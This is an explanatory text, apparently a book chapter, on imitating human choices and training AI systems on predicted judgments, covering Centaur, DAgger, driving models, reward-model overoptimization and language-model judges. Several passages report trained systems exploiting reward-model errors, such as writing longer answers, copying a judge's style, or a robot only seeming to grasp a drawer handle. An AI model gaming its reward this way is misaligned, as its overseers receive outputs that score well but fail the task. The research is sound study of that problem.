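A model that only repeats the person's last choice predicts this person almost perfectly. It has no earlier choice to repeat on the first play, but it predicts 98 of the 99 later choices correctly. It misses only the 56th, when the person switches machines. The tester then shows it that choice, so it predicts the new machine from the 57th play onwards.

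When the same model chooses on its own, it never switches machines, because it always repeats its own last choice. If it starts on the better machine, like the person, its expected total is 50 × 0.8 + 50 × 0.2 = 50 rewards. The person's expected total is 50 × 0.8 + 5 × 0.2 + 45 × 0.8 = 77. The model made only one error in the prediction test, but on its own it differs from the person on 45 plays.

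The negative log-likelihood doesn't reveal the problem either. A version of the rule that repeats with probability 98/99 scores 0.056 on these choices, against 0.693 for guessing. If this version samples its choices from its probabilities, it switches about once every 99 plays, but regardless of the rewards, so its expected total rises only to about 56.

A model that had learned to switch after a run of losses could predict at most one more choice correctly. The two models would therefore score almost the same on the prediction test, even though only one has learned how the game works. More records of the same kind would have the same weakness, since people stay with the same machine on nearly every play.

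### Centaur in three experiments

Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) used a repetition model like this one in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* to explain why a good predictor may not behave like a person. They then tested Centaur in both ways. For the independent runs, they drew each choice at random from Centaur's probabilities and added the choice and its result to the transcript.

One experiment used the game just described, with the same odds and a swap after the 50th play. The reference data came from a simulated learner, not from people. The learner starts by valuing each machine at 0.5. After each play, it moves the chosen machine's value halfway towards the result, which is 1 for a reward and 0 for nothing. A reward on the first play therefore raises that machine's value to 0.75, and the learner then chooses it again with probability 0.65.

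Centaur predicted the learner's choices better than Llama, the model it was built on, but when each model chose on its own, Llama's runs looked more like the learner's. After the swap, Centaur shifted only weakly away from the worse machine. In some runs it settled on one machine early and stayed with it, and in others it switched back and forth between the two as if at random.

This experiment can't show how far Centaur departs from people, because the learner was simulated. But Namazova and colleagues cite earlier research in which people switched machines several plays after such a swap, so a run that never switches would also be a poor imitation of a person.

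Centaur's training data included the horizon task, in which people play two slot machines four times as instructed and then choose freely either once or six times. With six choices ahead, people more often try the machine they know less about, because they can still use what they learn. Centaur predicted people's free choices about as well as a specialised model did. When Centaur chose on its own, it didn't try the less familiar machine more often with six choices ahead than with one, and its choices didn't improve as much over the six plays as people's did.

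The remaining experiment was the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, which Centaur hadn't trained on. Participants match cards by colour, shape or number without being told which one counts, and the correct rule changes from time to time. Centaur made far more errors than people when it acted alone. It often kept a rule after feedback that the rule was wrong, or dropped one after feedback that it was right. But a specialised model predicted people better than Centaur did on this test, so the result doesn't show that a model can predict people well and still choose badly. The evidence for that comes from the other two experiments, of which only the horizon task used human data.

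### Evidence in Centaur's favour

The researchers who built Centaur had already tried independent runs and found the results more encouraging. *Centaur*, a preprint by Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024), reports that the model earned about as much as people on the horizon task and explored uncertain options to a similar degree. The researchers also ran it on a task that separates two ways of learning, repeating choices that were rewarded and planning ahead from knowledge of how the task works. Some people mostly do one, some mostly do the other, and some mix them. Centaur's runs covered the same range, so it wasn't just reproducing an average participant.

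In another test, Centaur stood in for participants who had to guess another player's moves in economic games. It was right 64% of the time when the other player was human and 35% when the other player was an artificial agent with matching statistics. People had shown the same pattern. This supports the claim that Centaur has learned something specific to human behaviour, though guessing another player's moves is closer to prediction than to choosing for oneself.

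The two groups' results on the horizon task conflict less than they seem to. Binz and colleagues compared total reward and overall exploration, whereas Namazova and colleagues looked at how choices changed with the number of plays left. A model could explore as much as people do on average without exploring more when it had more plays left in which to benefit. Such a model might be acceptable to someone who wants typical totals, but it would be a poor substitute for a person who has to decide when exploring is worthwhile.

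*Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (Jagadish, Strittmatter and colleagues, 2026) offers stronger evidence that Centaur's choices reflect something true about people. The study used AUTOCOG, a system in which language models propose theories of human choice, design experiments to tell the theories apart and rewrite whichever theory does worse. AUTOCOG can recruit people for its experiments, but in this study Centaur made every choice. Each choice was between two products described by up to five features, some of which predicted quality more reliably than others.

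AUTOCOG began with two well-known theories: that people look only at the most reliable feature on which the products differ, and that they count the features on which each product is better. After 25 rounds, it had replaced both with two theories that combine features in more complicated ways. Jagadish and colleagues then tested all four by using them to predict how often real participants chose each product in ten experiments.

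| Theory | Mean squared error | Typical error in the predicted share |
|---|---|---|
| Better theory found on Centaur | 0.021 | 14 points |
| Other theory found on Centaur | 0.034 | 18 points |
| Most reliable feature only | 0.110 | 33 points |
| Counting features | 0.161 | 40 points |

Two theories that AUTOCOG had found using people instead of Centaur each had an error of 0.018. That is only slightly better, even though AUTOCOG had derived them from the same ten experiments, which gave them an advantage.

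This is a success on choices that no person had made. We learn less from it about how Centaur would handle the consequences of its choices, because the task had none. Participants received no feedback and each pair of products was unrelated to the last, so a strange choice on one trial couldn't create a strange situation on the next. Jagadish and colleagues give this as one reason their method worked despite the faults that Namazova and colleagues had found. They also point out that AUTOCOG only required Centaur to favour the better of two theories, which is easier than matching people's behaviour exactly. A model that calls people from a waiting room would have to meet the harder standard, because each call changes who is left.

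### Predicting people and acting well

A model that chooses on its own can be meant to behave like people or to do the task well, and it may succeed at one but fail at the other. *S1CogBench* (Hou, 2026), a single-author preprint from November 2026, tests both on 24 psychological tasks. It focuses on small models, such as Nox, that choose from a fixed list without writing any text, which makes them fast enough to use inside automated systems. Hou compares them with Minitaur, which is smaller than Centaur but trained on the same human data.

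The results on the card-sorting test, where each card has four possible matches, separate the two aims:

| | Error in predicting people (lower is better) | Correct choices when acting alone |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 1.386 | 25.0% |
| Nox | 1.552 | 32.1% |
| Minitaur | 1.344 | 28.2% |
| People | – | 50.0% |

Nox made the best choices on its own of the seven open models, but it predicted people's choices worse than guessing would. This can happen when a model is often confident in a card that people didn't choose. Nox's lead doesn't mean much, though, since it was still 18 points below people.

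On the horizon task, Nox ranked first on both prediction, with an error of 0.408, and reward. Minitaur's prediction error was only 0.001 higher, and those scores come from just six people, so their order on prediction could easily be chance. A simple learning model fitted to other participants predicted people slightly better than either, with an error of 0.400, but earned less reward than Nox.

Hou also found the weakness that Namazova and colleagues had reported, despite the models' good average scores on this task. With six choices ahead instead of one, people chose the less familiar machine 10 percentage points more often. The models, including Minitaur, received the same histories as those people, but their predictions changed by between −0.5 and 2.6 points. This makes it more believable that a model can predict most choices in the task while missing the effect that psychologists designed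 the task to reveal, though it doesn't settle whether the full-sized Centaur does so.

### Taking the likeliest option or drawing at random

The figures for card sorting also depend on how each model turned its probabilities into actions. In that comparison, Nox took its likeliest option, while Minitaur drew at random. Hou then applied both rules to every model:

| Task | Model | Correct when taking the likeliest option | Correct when drawing at random |
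|---|---|---|---|
| Card sorting | Minitaur | 34.3% | 27.1% |
| Card sorting | Nox | 32.1% | 28.7% |
| Horizon task | Minitaur | 84.0% | 70.9% |
| Horizon task | Nox | 86.0% | 80.7% |

When every model took its most likely option, Minitaur was the best at both sorting cards and predicting people. Much of the apparent conflict between the two rankings therefore came from the action rule. Some conflict remained, because Nox still chose better than chance while predicting people worse than chance.

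Choosing the most likely option raised the score in all four cases, but it didn't make Minitaur behave more like people. Minitaur repeated a rule that had just been shown to be wrong on 48.5% of card-sorting trials, compared with 16.9% when it drew at random and 7.3% for people. Its accuracy rose because it also kept using correct rules for longer. Its behaviour became more like that of the model that repeats its last choice.

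Minitaur did even worse on a task in which the better of two options changed every so often. It chose the same option on all 800 trials and was right 49% of the time. Its probability for that option varied between 0.56 and 0.93, so it was responding to something, but the probability never fell below one half. A clinic that looked only at these probabilities would see the model adjusting to events, and would need an independent run to find out that the adjustments never changed its choice.

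Drawing at random would have broken the pattern, but also made the model abandon good options by chance. In the waiting room, the better rule depends on why the nurses' choices vary. If they vary because the nurses notice things missing from the record, a random draw may match how often the nurses make each choice but still call the wrong patient in any given case. A developer should try both rules in independent runs and report which one produced each result, because changing the rule changes the system even when the trained weights stay the same.

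### How small errors compound

An imitator's errors compound when they lead it into unfamiliar situations. In 2010, Ross and Bagnell worked out how much this can worsen its performance. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) restates the result.

Suppose the imitator makes $T$ decisions in a row, and each decision costs between 0 and 1. In situations that people reach, it departs from their choice with an average probability of $\epsilon$ per decision. For simplicity, assume that people always choose the same way in the same situation. The argument then goes as follows:

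1. Until its first error, the imitator has done exactly what people would have done. It is therefore still in the kind of situation where its error rate is $\epsilon$.
2. The probability of at least one error in $T$ decisions is at most $\epsilon T$.
3. An error may lead to situations the record doesn't cover. In the worst case every decision goes wrong, which costs at most $T$.

Multiplying the probability of an error by its greatest possible cost gives

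$$\text{expected extra cost} \le \epsilon T \times T = \epsilon T^2$$

With an error rate of 0.001 and 100 decisions per run, $\epsilon T$ is 0.1 and $\epsilon T^2$ is 10. A developer who looked only at the prediction test would expect one error in every ten runs, but in the worst case, the average loss is equivalent to ten bad decisions in every run.

That worst case occurs, for example, when an imitator gets its first decision wrong one time in ten, ruins the whole run whenever it does, and otherwise never errs. Over 100 decisions, its error rate averages 0.001, and its average loss is 0.1 × 100 = 10.

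Errors that are spread out can be nearly as harmful. In an example by Kääriäinen, cited by Ross and colleagues, a model predicts each item in a sequence from the one before. An error makes the next input wrong, so the next prediction is wrong too, and this continues until another error happens to correct it. With the same error rate and length, Kääriäinen's formula gives 4.7 mistakes on average instead of 0.1.

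The extra cost can be lower than this bound because many errors are easy to recover from. If the imitator calls the wrong patient, it can usually call the right one next, after a short delay. Ross and colleagues write $u$ for the most that one wrong choice can add to the total cost if a person makes every later decision. The extra cost is then at most $u\epsilon T$. With $u = 2$ and the same error rate and length, this limit is 0.2.

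This better bound holds only if $\epsilon$ is the error rate in the situations that the imitator itself reaches, which a prediction test can't measure. If the training records never include six level-2 patients waiting, the imitator may err far more often than once in a thousand in that situation.

### Asking people about situations the model creates

Ross and colleagues' solution was to collect human choices in those situations. Their method is called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation:

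1. Train an imitator on a record of people's choices.
2. Let it act, and record the situations it gets into.
3. Ask a person what they would do in each of those situations.
4. Add the answers to the record, train again on all of it and repeat.

In the clinic, a developer could run the imitator in a simulated waiting room until the level-2 patients accumulated, and then ask a nurse which patient she would call next. Training on her answers would teach the imitator how to clear a queue that she would never have let form.

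Ross and colleagues tested the method on a racing game in which the kart can fall off a track floating in space. A person demonstrated the steering. Plain imitation didn't improve with more demonstration laps, because the person's laps were nearly all alike and none showed how to recover from a mistake. With DAgger, each round of training added one lap of about 1,000 decisions. The kart almost never fell off after five rounds, and not at all after 15.

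A similar fault appeared in a Super Mario game, where the demonstrator, a planning program, always jumped well before reaching an obstacle. A plain imitator that jumped too late ended up pressed against the obstacle, and often stayed there because the record didn't cover that position. DAgger added the position to the training data, along with the demonstrator's way out of it.

The method is still in use. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) describes it as a standard way to reduce compounding errors and tests a variant on robots. Robot builders also let a model commit to several movements at a time, so it has fewer chances to go wrong.

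DAgger's main drawback is that it needs more human input. The system may eventually choose with nobody present, but people have to keep supplying labels until then. In a hospital, the early rounds would also have to be simulated, since an imitator that is still learning to handle long queues could harm real patients. A nurse who has never seen such a queue may be unsure what she would do, so her answers may be less consistent than the choices in the original record.

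### When errors need not compound

For more than a decade, the $T^2$ in the bound was a standard argument for using methods like DAgger instead of plain imitation. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) showed that plain imitation can do better than this argument suggests if it minimises the negative log-likelihood, as many imitation methods already do.

The older argument treats the error rate $\epsilon$ as fixed while the run gets longer. Foster and colleagues instead asked how much an imitator can learn from $n$ complete recorded runs. If a person applies the same rule at every step, a longer run contains more examples of that rule, so the error rate per decision can fall as the runs get longer. They also count errors differently, by asking whether the imitator departs from the person anywhere in a run. For a person who always chooses the same way in the same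 situation, they proved that, with probability at least $1 - \delta$,

$$\text{expected loss} \le \frac{8R\,\ln(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

Here $R$ is the largest total reward possible in a run, and $|\Pi|$ is the number of different rules the model could have learned. If $|\Pi|$ doesn't grow with the length of the run, the length matters only through $R$. If each decision is worth up to 1, then $R = T$ and the loss grows in proportion to $T$ instead of $T^2$.

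With 1,000 possible rules, 10,000 recorded runs of 100 decisions each and $\delta$ = 0.05, the loss is at most about 0.85. A neural network can represent far more rules, so this figure only illustrates how the formula works.

Foster and colleagues also proved that asking people about new situations can't improve on this result in general, though it helps in particular cases. For instance, a person's first move may be hard to imitate, while recovering from a wrong first move is easy. DAgger can then learn the recovery without learning to imitate the first move.

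Their guarantee depends on conditions that human decisions often don't meet. People don't always choose the same way in the same situation, as the repeated kidney questions showed. Foster and colleagues proved that when people choose inconsistently, the number of runs needed can again grow with $T^2$.

The model must also be able to represent the person's rule exactly. Foster and colleagues ensured this in their experiments by using neural networks as the experts and training imitators of the same design. When they lengthened the runs in a walking simulation and an Atari game, the imitators did no worse relative to the experts. In a task about closing brackets, the imitators did fall further behind on longer sequences, because the expert's rule became more complicated.

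A clinic whose record lacks the patients' vital signs can't meet this condition, since no rule based on the remaining facts reproduces the nurses' choices. *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (2025) calls the resulting error irreducible, because neither a better training method nor more computing power removes it. *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) tested imitators on partly observable simulated tasks. Plain imitation did much worse in longer runs, and DAgger was less affected. The paper compares this with the results of Foster and colleagues, and suggests that errors compound more because the model can't represent the expert than because it has too little data. For the clinic, recording the pulse may therefore help more than recording another year of calls.

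*Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) notes that an imitator's errors seem to compound less when it picks from a list, as in triage, than when it sets a continuous quantity such as a steering angle. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that with continuous actions, the error can grow exponentially with the length of the run, even in a system that is stable under the expert's control.

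### Learning to drive

Driving has tested imitation more thoroughly than most tasks, because human drivers produce enormous records and each error a car makes affects where it is next. Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018), in *ChauffeurNet*, found that plain imitation could not handle complex driving, even with 30 million examples. They added artificial disturbances to the recorded driving to create near-collisions and drifts off the road, and they penalised the model for bad outcomes.

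Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, compared imitation with a combination of imitation and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to earn a numerical reward. Most of them worked at the robotaxi company Waymo. They trained on more than 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco, cut into 10-second segments. Their combined method maximised

$$\text{expected total reward} + \lambda \times \text{log-likelihood of the recorded actions}$$

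where $\lambda$ sets the weight of imitation. The reward only penalised the car for coming within a metre of another vehicle or too near the edge of the road. Imitation supplied everything else about normal driving. In familiar situations the model could follow the record, and in situations that human drivers rarely met, the reward still told it what to avoid.

On the most dangerous 1% of segments, combining imitation with reinforcement learning led to over 38% fewer failures than imitation alone. A failure meant hitting something or leaving the road at any point in the segment. Reinforcement learning alone did worse than the combination, and it produced more swerving and abrupt acceleration because its reward did not include driving normally.

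This is good evidence for adding a reward, but it has two limitations. The reward penalised almost exactly what the researchers counted as failure, which gave the combined method an advantage on that measure. The test was also a simulation in which other road users repeated their recorded movements whatever the car did. Real drivers might have braked to avoid some of the collisions, or reacted to the car in ways that caused others.

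In 2026, models trained only by imitation still do poorly on long drives. *CLEAR* (2026) reports that earlier models failed every route in a demanding simulated set despite large-scale imitation, and that further training with reinforcement learning improved results greatly. KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026) describes an openly released driving model and names the "copycat problem" as one of two main challenges in training such systems. As in the slot-machine example, an imitator with this problem learns to repeat its previous action. In recorded driving each action is usually close to the last, so the model may keep a stopped car stopped simply because it was already stopped.

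Waymo's cars have driven more than 200 million miles without human drivers, according to the company's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026). This shows that a machine can make a long series of connected decisions with nobody at the wheel. It doesn't show that imitation is enough, since Waymo also trains its software on simulated dangerous events, according to The News' *Waymo trains robotaxis in virtual cities using DeepMind’s Genie 3*.

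A clinic that wanted to copy this approach would have trouble finding a suitable reward. It would need to know, for example, whether an hour's wait was worse for a frightened child than for an old man in pain, and no instrument can measure that the way a simulator measures the distance to the next car. The clinic would have to get that judgment from people, or from a model that predicts what they would say.

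## Using predicted judgments to train another system

A reward model, trained on people's comparisons, can supply predicted judgments. Training a second system on the reward model's scores is the most common way to replace people with predicted human choices in AI training. This use tests the predictions in a different way, because the second system learns to produce whatever scores highest, including outputs that the reward model overrates.

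### From comparisons to a trained system

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, used this method to train simulated robots and Atari players without giving them a reward formula. Three processes ran side by side:

1. The system acted, and reinforcement learning adjusted it to earn higher scores from the current reward model.
2. People watched pairs of clips of its behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and picked the better clip.
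3. The reward model trained on all the comparisons so far, using the Bradley–Terry rule.

Each comparison took a person three to five seconds. With 700 comparisons per task, the simulated robots did nearly as well as robots trained on the true reward. The Atari games used 5,500 comparisons each, and the results were more mixed. The researchers also taught a simulated robot to do backflips, using 900 comparisons made in less than an hour. Nobody had to write a formula for a good backflip or demonstrate the move. The reward model scored all of the system's behaviour, although people judged less than 1% of it.

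In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues applied the method to language models that summarise Reddit posts. They collected 64,832 comparisons between summaries, which took thousands of hours of paid work. They first trained a model to imitate human-written summaries, then trained it to write summaries that the reward model scored highly. People preferred the summaries of a model with 1.3 billion parameters to the human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger that was trained only to imitate. Some of the improvement came from writing longer summaries.

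### How selection finds the errors

Suppose a reward model scores 16 equally good summaries, and its errors are independent and normally distributed with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. The score of a randomly picked summary is right on average. But the summary with the highest score is the one with the largest error in its favour. The largest of 16 such errors averages about 1.77 standard deviations, so a developer who keeps the highest-scoring summary will overestimate its quality by that much on average.

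This does no harm by itself, because the summaries were all equally good. If their true quality varies as much as the errors do, choosing the top score helps. The winner's score then averages 2.50, and half of that reflects true quality, so the developer gains 1.25 standard deviations of quality, compared with 1.77 from a perfect reward model.

Rare, large errors are more dangerous. Suppose a reward model ranks summaries perfectly, except that one summary in 1,000 contains an invented detail that makes it worthless, and the reward model gives that summary the top score. This reward model still picks the better of two random summaries 99.8% of the time. The table shows how both reward models perform as the developer chooses from more summaries.

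| Summaries to choose from | Random errors: how much the winner is overrated, in standard deviations | Rare error: chance that a worthless summary wins |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.1% |
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.4% |
| 16 | 1.77 | 1.6% |
| 100 | 2.51 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 63% |

Reinforcement learning can have the same effect without anyone seeing a list of candidates. It makes high-scoring outputs more likely at each step, so an output that was once rare can become the system's usual answer.

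The clinic's scheduling program could run into this problem. If senior nurses compare only sensible queue orders, the better order will usually be the one with the shorter average wait, and the reward model will learn to favour short average waits. The scheduler can then shorten the average further by putting every patient with a sprained ankle ahead of the woman with chest pain. None of the comparisons included an order like this, so the reward model didn't learn that it was bad.

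Some errors are harmless. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a reward model that adds the same amount to every score. This makes every score wrong but leaves the ranking correct, so the search still finds the right output.

### Where true quality starts to fall

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how far a system can be optimised against a reward model before the true quality of its outputs falls. Asking people to judge every stage of training would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and called its scores the gold scores. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of outputs, and they used 90% of the pairs to train smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised outputs against the smaller models and checked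 the gold scores of those outputs.

They optimised in two ways. In best-of-$n$ selection, a language model writes $n$ answers and the reward model picks one. The other way was reinforcement learning. For both, they measured how far the outputs had drifted from those of the original model, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$\text{KL} = \text{average of } \ln\frac{\text{new probability of the output}}{\text{original probability of the output}}$$

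The average runs over the outputs of the new system. For best-of-$n$, the divergence is $\ln n - (n-1)/n$, or about 1.8 when $n$ is 16 and 5.9 when it is 1,000. Writing $d$ for its square root, Gao and colleagues found that these curves fitted the gold score well:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

$$R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

Here $\alpha$ reflects how fast quality rises at first, and $\beta$ reflects how strongly the reward model's errors reduce it. The values differ between the two methods. The gold score peaks where its slope is zero, at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ for best-of-$n$ and $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ for reinforcement learning. Beyond the peak, the gold score falls while the smaller reward model's score keeps rising.

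With invented values of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, best-of-$n$ peaks at $d = 2$, which means choosing from about 147 answers. All the gain disappears at $d = 4$, but reaching that point would take about 24 million answers. Past the peak, the gain from best-of-$n$ therefore shrinks slowly as the number of answers grows. Reinforcement learning has no similar built-in limit, because each step starts from the system that the last step produced.

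Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ curve after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then accurately predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$. Training on more comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000, reward models barely beat guessing. Gao and colleagues worked out that random errors like those in the 16-summary example could slow the rise in quality but never reverse it. They attributed most of the fall in quality to outputs unlike those the reward model had trained on.

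One example shows why the gold score is an imperfect stand-in for people. The question was "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The best of 10 answers was "A sponge". The best of 100 was a tornado, which the gold model rated much lower. The best of 30,000 was a pothole, which it rated slightly above the sponge.

Stiennon and colleagues trained systems to optimise an earlier version of their reward model to different degrees, then asked people to compare the results with human-written summaries. Light optimisation improved the summaries. With further optimisation, people liked them less than the reward model predicted, and eventually its scores were negatively correlated with people's preferences.

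### How good current reward models are

Reward models have improved since then, and some train on far more data. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) describes one that used more than 2.4 million comparisons, some from people and some from AI. But reward models still make many errors on hard examples. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 100 of them, usually on picking the one correct answer out of four. The best averaged 84.1%, against 25% for guessing. It scored only 66.3% on questions with a precise instruction that a few lines of code can check, such as answering without the letter u.

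That test mostly measures whether an answer is correct. *DualEval* (2026) reports that a proprietary reward model picked the answer people had preferred on 72% to 88% of pairs, depending on the subject, and a public one did so on 57% to 71%. These figures may be closer to the highest achievable rate than they look, because Stiennon and colleagues' own researchers agreed with each other on only 73% of summaries. But people don't always disagree that much. In *IsoVRBench* (2026), which tests reward models for video, people agreed with the correct answer on 84% to 100% of pairs and beat the best reward model on every controlled test.

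One person's tastes are harder to predict. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) lists results for six reward models in three subject areas, and they matched individuals' preferences between 49% and 75% of the time. A clinic that trains one reward model on every senior nurse's comparisons has the same problem as a clinic that pools their triage decisions.

A reward model that predicts human judgments more accurately doesn't necessarily train a better system. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) compared reward models that reason before giving a verdict with ones that answer directly. The reasoning models predicted the preferred story more accurately at every size. But when the researchers used both kinds to train story-writing systems, the direct models produced the better system in seven of eight matched comparisons. In one comparison, the system trained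 with a reasoning model reached an Elo rating of 803 and then fell to 501, while the one trained with a direct model peaked at 961. Elo ratings, also used in chess, are based on the results of head-to-head contests.

The reasoning itself may not have caused this result, because the two kinds of reward model were also trained differently. The judge of the contests was another model, which had learned from Reddit votes and matched only 79% of them. A limited follow-up with a different judge was inconclusive.

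*Goodhart in the Planner* (2026) found a similar problem in robot control, where the learned reward could be checked against the true one. A planner generated many variations of an imitator's plan and favoured those that a learned reward model scored highly. Searching harder lowered the true reward on every task except opening a window. The reward model trained on 300 human labels went wrong fastest. Using that model, the robot tried to open a drawer by moving its hand in front of the handle without touching it. Earlier tests on held-out data had not revealed the problem.

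Malik and colleagues found that scores on their benchmark predict results well when a developer uses a reward model for best-of-$n$ selection. In reinforcement learning, even a high-scoring reward model can give much worse results if it comes from a different family of language models than the system it trains. A developer can therefore use a benchmark to rule out poor reward models, but has to test the remaining ones in training.

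### Letting a language model be the judge

A language model can also make the comparisons in place of people, which developers call AI feedback. The model follows criteria from the developer, such as a marking scheme for one task or a list of general principles. Developers can use its judgments to train a reward model or to reward the second system directly.

This removes people from the individual judgments, but somebody still has to write the criteria, choose the judge and decide whether its verdicts are good enough. Even with a principle such as "prefer the fairer queue", the judge has to decide what fair means when a frightened child and an old man in pain are both waiting. Human input also enters through the judge's training data, which includes human writing and sometimes human ratings. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) points out that judges trained on ratings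 inherit the raters' biases and inconsistencies.

*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 language models as judges, the newest from March 2026. On a set of conversations that human experts had compared, the judges agreed with the experts 79% to 85% of the time, excluding ties. Corrected for chance in the same way as the model stability measure for the kidney patients, the agreement was only 0.38 to 0.51, where 1 would be perfect. The correction for chance doesn't fully explain a drop that large, because 85% agreement would have given 0.70 if the experts had favoured each side equally often. The corrected figure probably includes the ties, which are harder to match.

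The corrected figure varied much more on questions with a correct answer, from 0.27 to 0.88. Some judges are clearly better than others at recognising a right answer. All the judges did about equally well on matters of preference, perhaps because the experts' own disagreements limited how well any judge could do.

*Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) supports that explanation. The correlation between a judge's scores and the average of three human raters was 0.58 for images but only about 0.16 for invented acronyms, and the raters agreed with each other about as little as the judge agreed with them. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior* (2026) concludes from wider evidence that well-prompted judges match people at least as well as people match each other on subjective questions. That is a good reason to use a judge to survey quality, but a weaker reason to train on its judgments,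 because training pushes a system towards the cases where the judge is wrong.

Agreement between several AI judges is even weaker evidence. In *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026), one language model labelled 2,400 answers to legal questions and three others checked its work. Pairs of judges agreed 84% of the time on whether the source documents supported an answer. But the label "fully supported" applied to 86% of answers, so judges who assigned it at random at that rate would have agreed at least 74% of the time.

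Judges also have known biases, and some matter more for training than others:

- Some judges favour whichever answer comes first, or whichever comes second. Norman and colleagues found almost no such bias in Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, but Alibaba's small Qwen 3 8B picked the same position about 69% of the time. It also gave nearly identical verdicts when asked again, so consistency doesn't show that a judge is fair. The trained system can't control where its answer appears if the order is random, so this bias mostly adds noise. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends asking twice with the order swapped, and treating a changed verdict as a tie or sending it to a person.
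- A preference for long answers is more dangerous, because a system can learn to write longer ones. Stiennon and colleagues' reward model had this bias. When people edited a summary to be both better and shorter, it preferred the edited version 63% of the time, compared with 76% for people. Norman and colleagues found hardly any length bias in their 21 judges, but they tested existing answers, and no system had trained to please those judges.
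- Judges tend to favour their own writing and, according to *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026), other text that is familiar to them. A system could learn to write in the judge's style without its answers getting any better.

*Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (2026) found that language models matched human labels more often when they scored each output separately than when they chose between two outputs.

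### Comparing the remedies

Christiano and colleagues tested a system trained only on comparisons that people made at the start of training. In Pong, it sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to endless rallies. Comparisons made throughout training prevented this kind of failure because people could mark down the new behaviour. The same reasoning supports asking a nurse about queues that the imitator has created.

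Gao and colleagues used their curve to estimate that, under simplifying assumptions, training a new reward model on fresh labels in each of $k$ rounds adds $\beta d \ln k$ to the final score. Going from one round to two adds $0.69\,\beta d$, and adding the same amount again takes two more rounds. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, also reports that each round of retraining helps less than the last. Retraining has the most direct evidence of the remedies, but it requires people to keep labeling for as long as the system is training.

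**Limits on drift.** Stiennon and colleagues subtracted a penalty from the reward for each summary:

$$\text{reward} = \text{score} - \lambda \ln\frac{\text{new probability of the summary}}{\text{original probability of the summary}}$$

The penalty subtracts $2.3\lambda$ from the reward for a summary that the system has become ten times as likely to write. This discourages the system from moving to outputs unlike those the reward model was trained on. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, however, the penalty only had the same effect as stopping training early. At any amount of drift, the gold score was the same with or without the penalty, though they warn that this may depend on the training settings.

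The developer still has to decide how much drift to allow. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, relate the limit to the number of comparisons $M$. In a simplified model where the quality of outputs follows a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, they proved that

$$\text{average gain in quality} \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

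where $K$ is the KL divergence allowed and $p$ is the share of all possible outputs that could answer a given prompt. Allowing more drift than the logarithm can't raise this limit, and it risks exploiting the reward model's errors. More comparisons raise the limit slowly. With $p = 1$, it is $3.9\sigma$ for 1,000 comparisons and $5.4\sigma$ for a million. A curve of this shape fitted their experiments closely, but a large reward model again stood in for people.

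A clinic can't use either formula to predict where its own scheduler will peak. To find out, the clinic could save versions of the scheduler from several stages of training and ask nurses to compare the queue orders those versions produce, as Stiennon and colleagues did with summaries.

A developer can train several reward models, called an ensemble, and combine their scores so that any one model's error has less effect. Averaging four models with independent errors halves the typical error. In the 16-summary example, the winner would then be overrated by 0.88 standard deviations instead of 1.77. If all four models make the same errors, averaging does not reduce them.

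*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal, 2023) found that real ensembles fall between these extremes. The ensembles reduced the damage, and worked better when their members had learned from general text separately than when they differed only in the final stage of training. But the trained systems still learned to exploit faults that every member shared. Four reward models that learned from the same nurses' comparisons will probably all favour the short average wait. Running several models also takes more computing, and *UMM-RM* (2025) describes newer designs that reduce this by sharing parts of the network.

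**Checks against facts.** When a program can test an output directly, the developer doesn't need to predict anyone's opinion of it. In *Goodhart in the Planner*, when the scorer had access to the true reward, searching harder maintained or improved results on every task but one. Direct testing is the best protection against overrated outputs, but only for what the test covers. The clinic can measure whether each level-2 patient saw a physician within 15 minutes. If the scheduler were rewarded for that alone, its reward wouldn't depend on how long the man with abdominal pain waits, and the clinic would still need the nurses' judgment to decide how much his wait should count.

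## Going beyond what the recorded people could do

A clinic that trains a model on its nurses' choices might get better decisions than the nurses make, even though imitation only rewards the model for matching them. By 1970 psychologists had found that a crude model of an expert's judgments is often more accurate than the expert, and researchers have since trained chess models that outplay everyone they learned from.

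### Models of 29 psychologists

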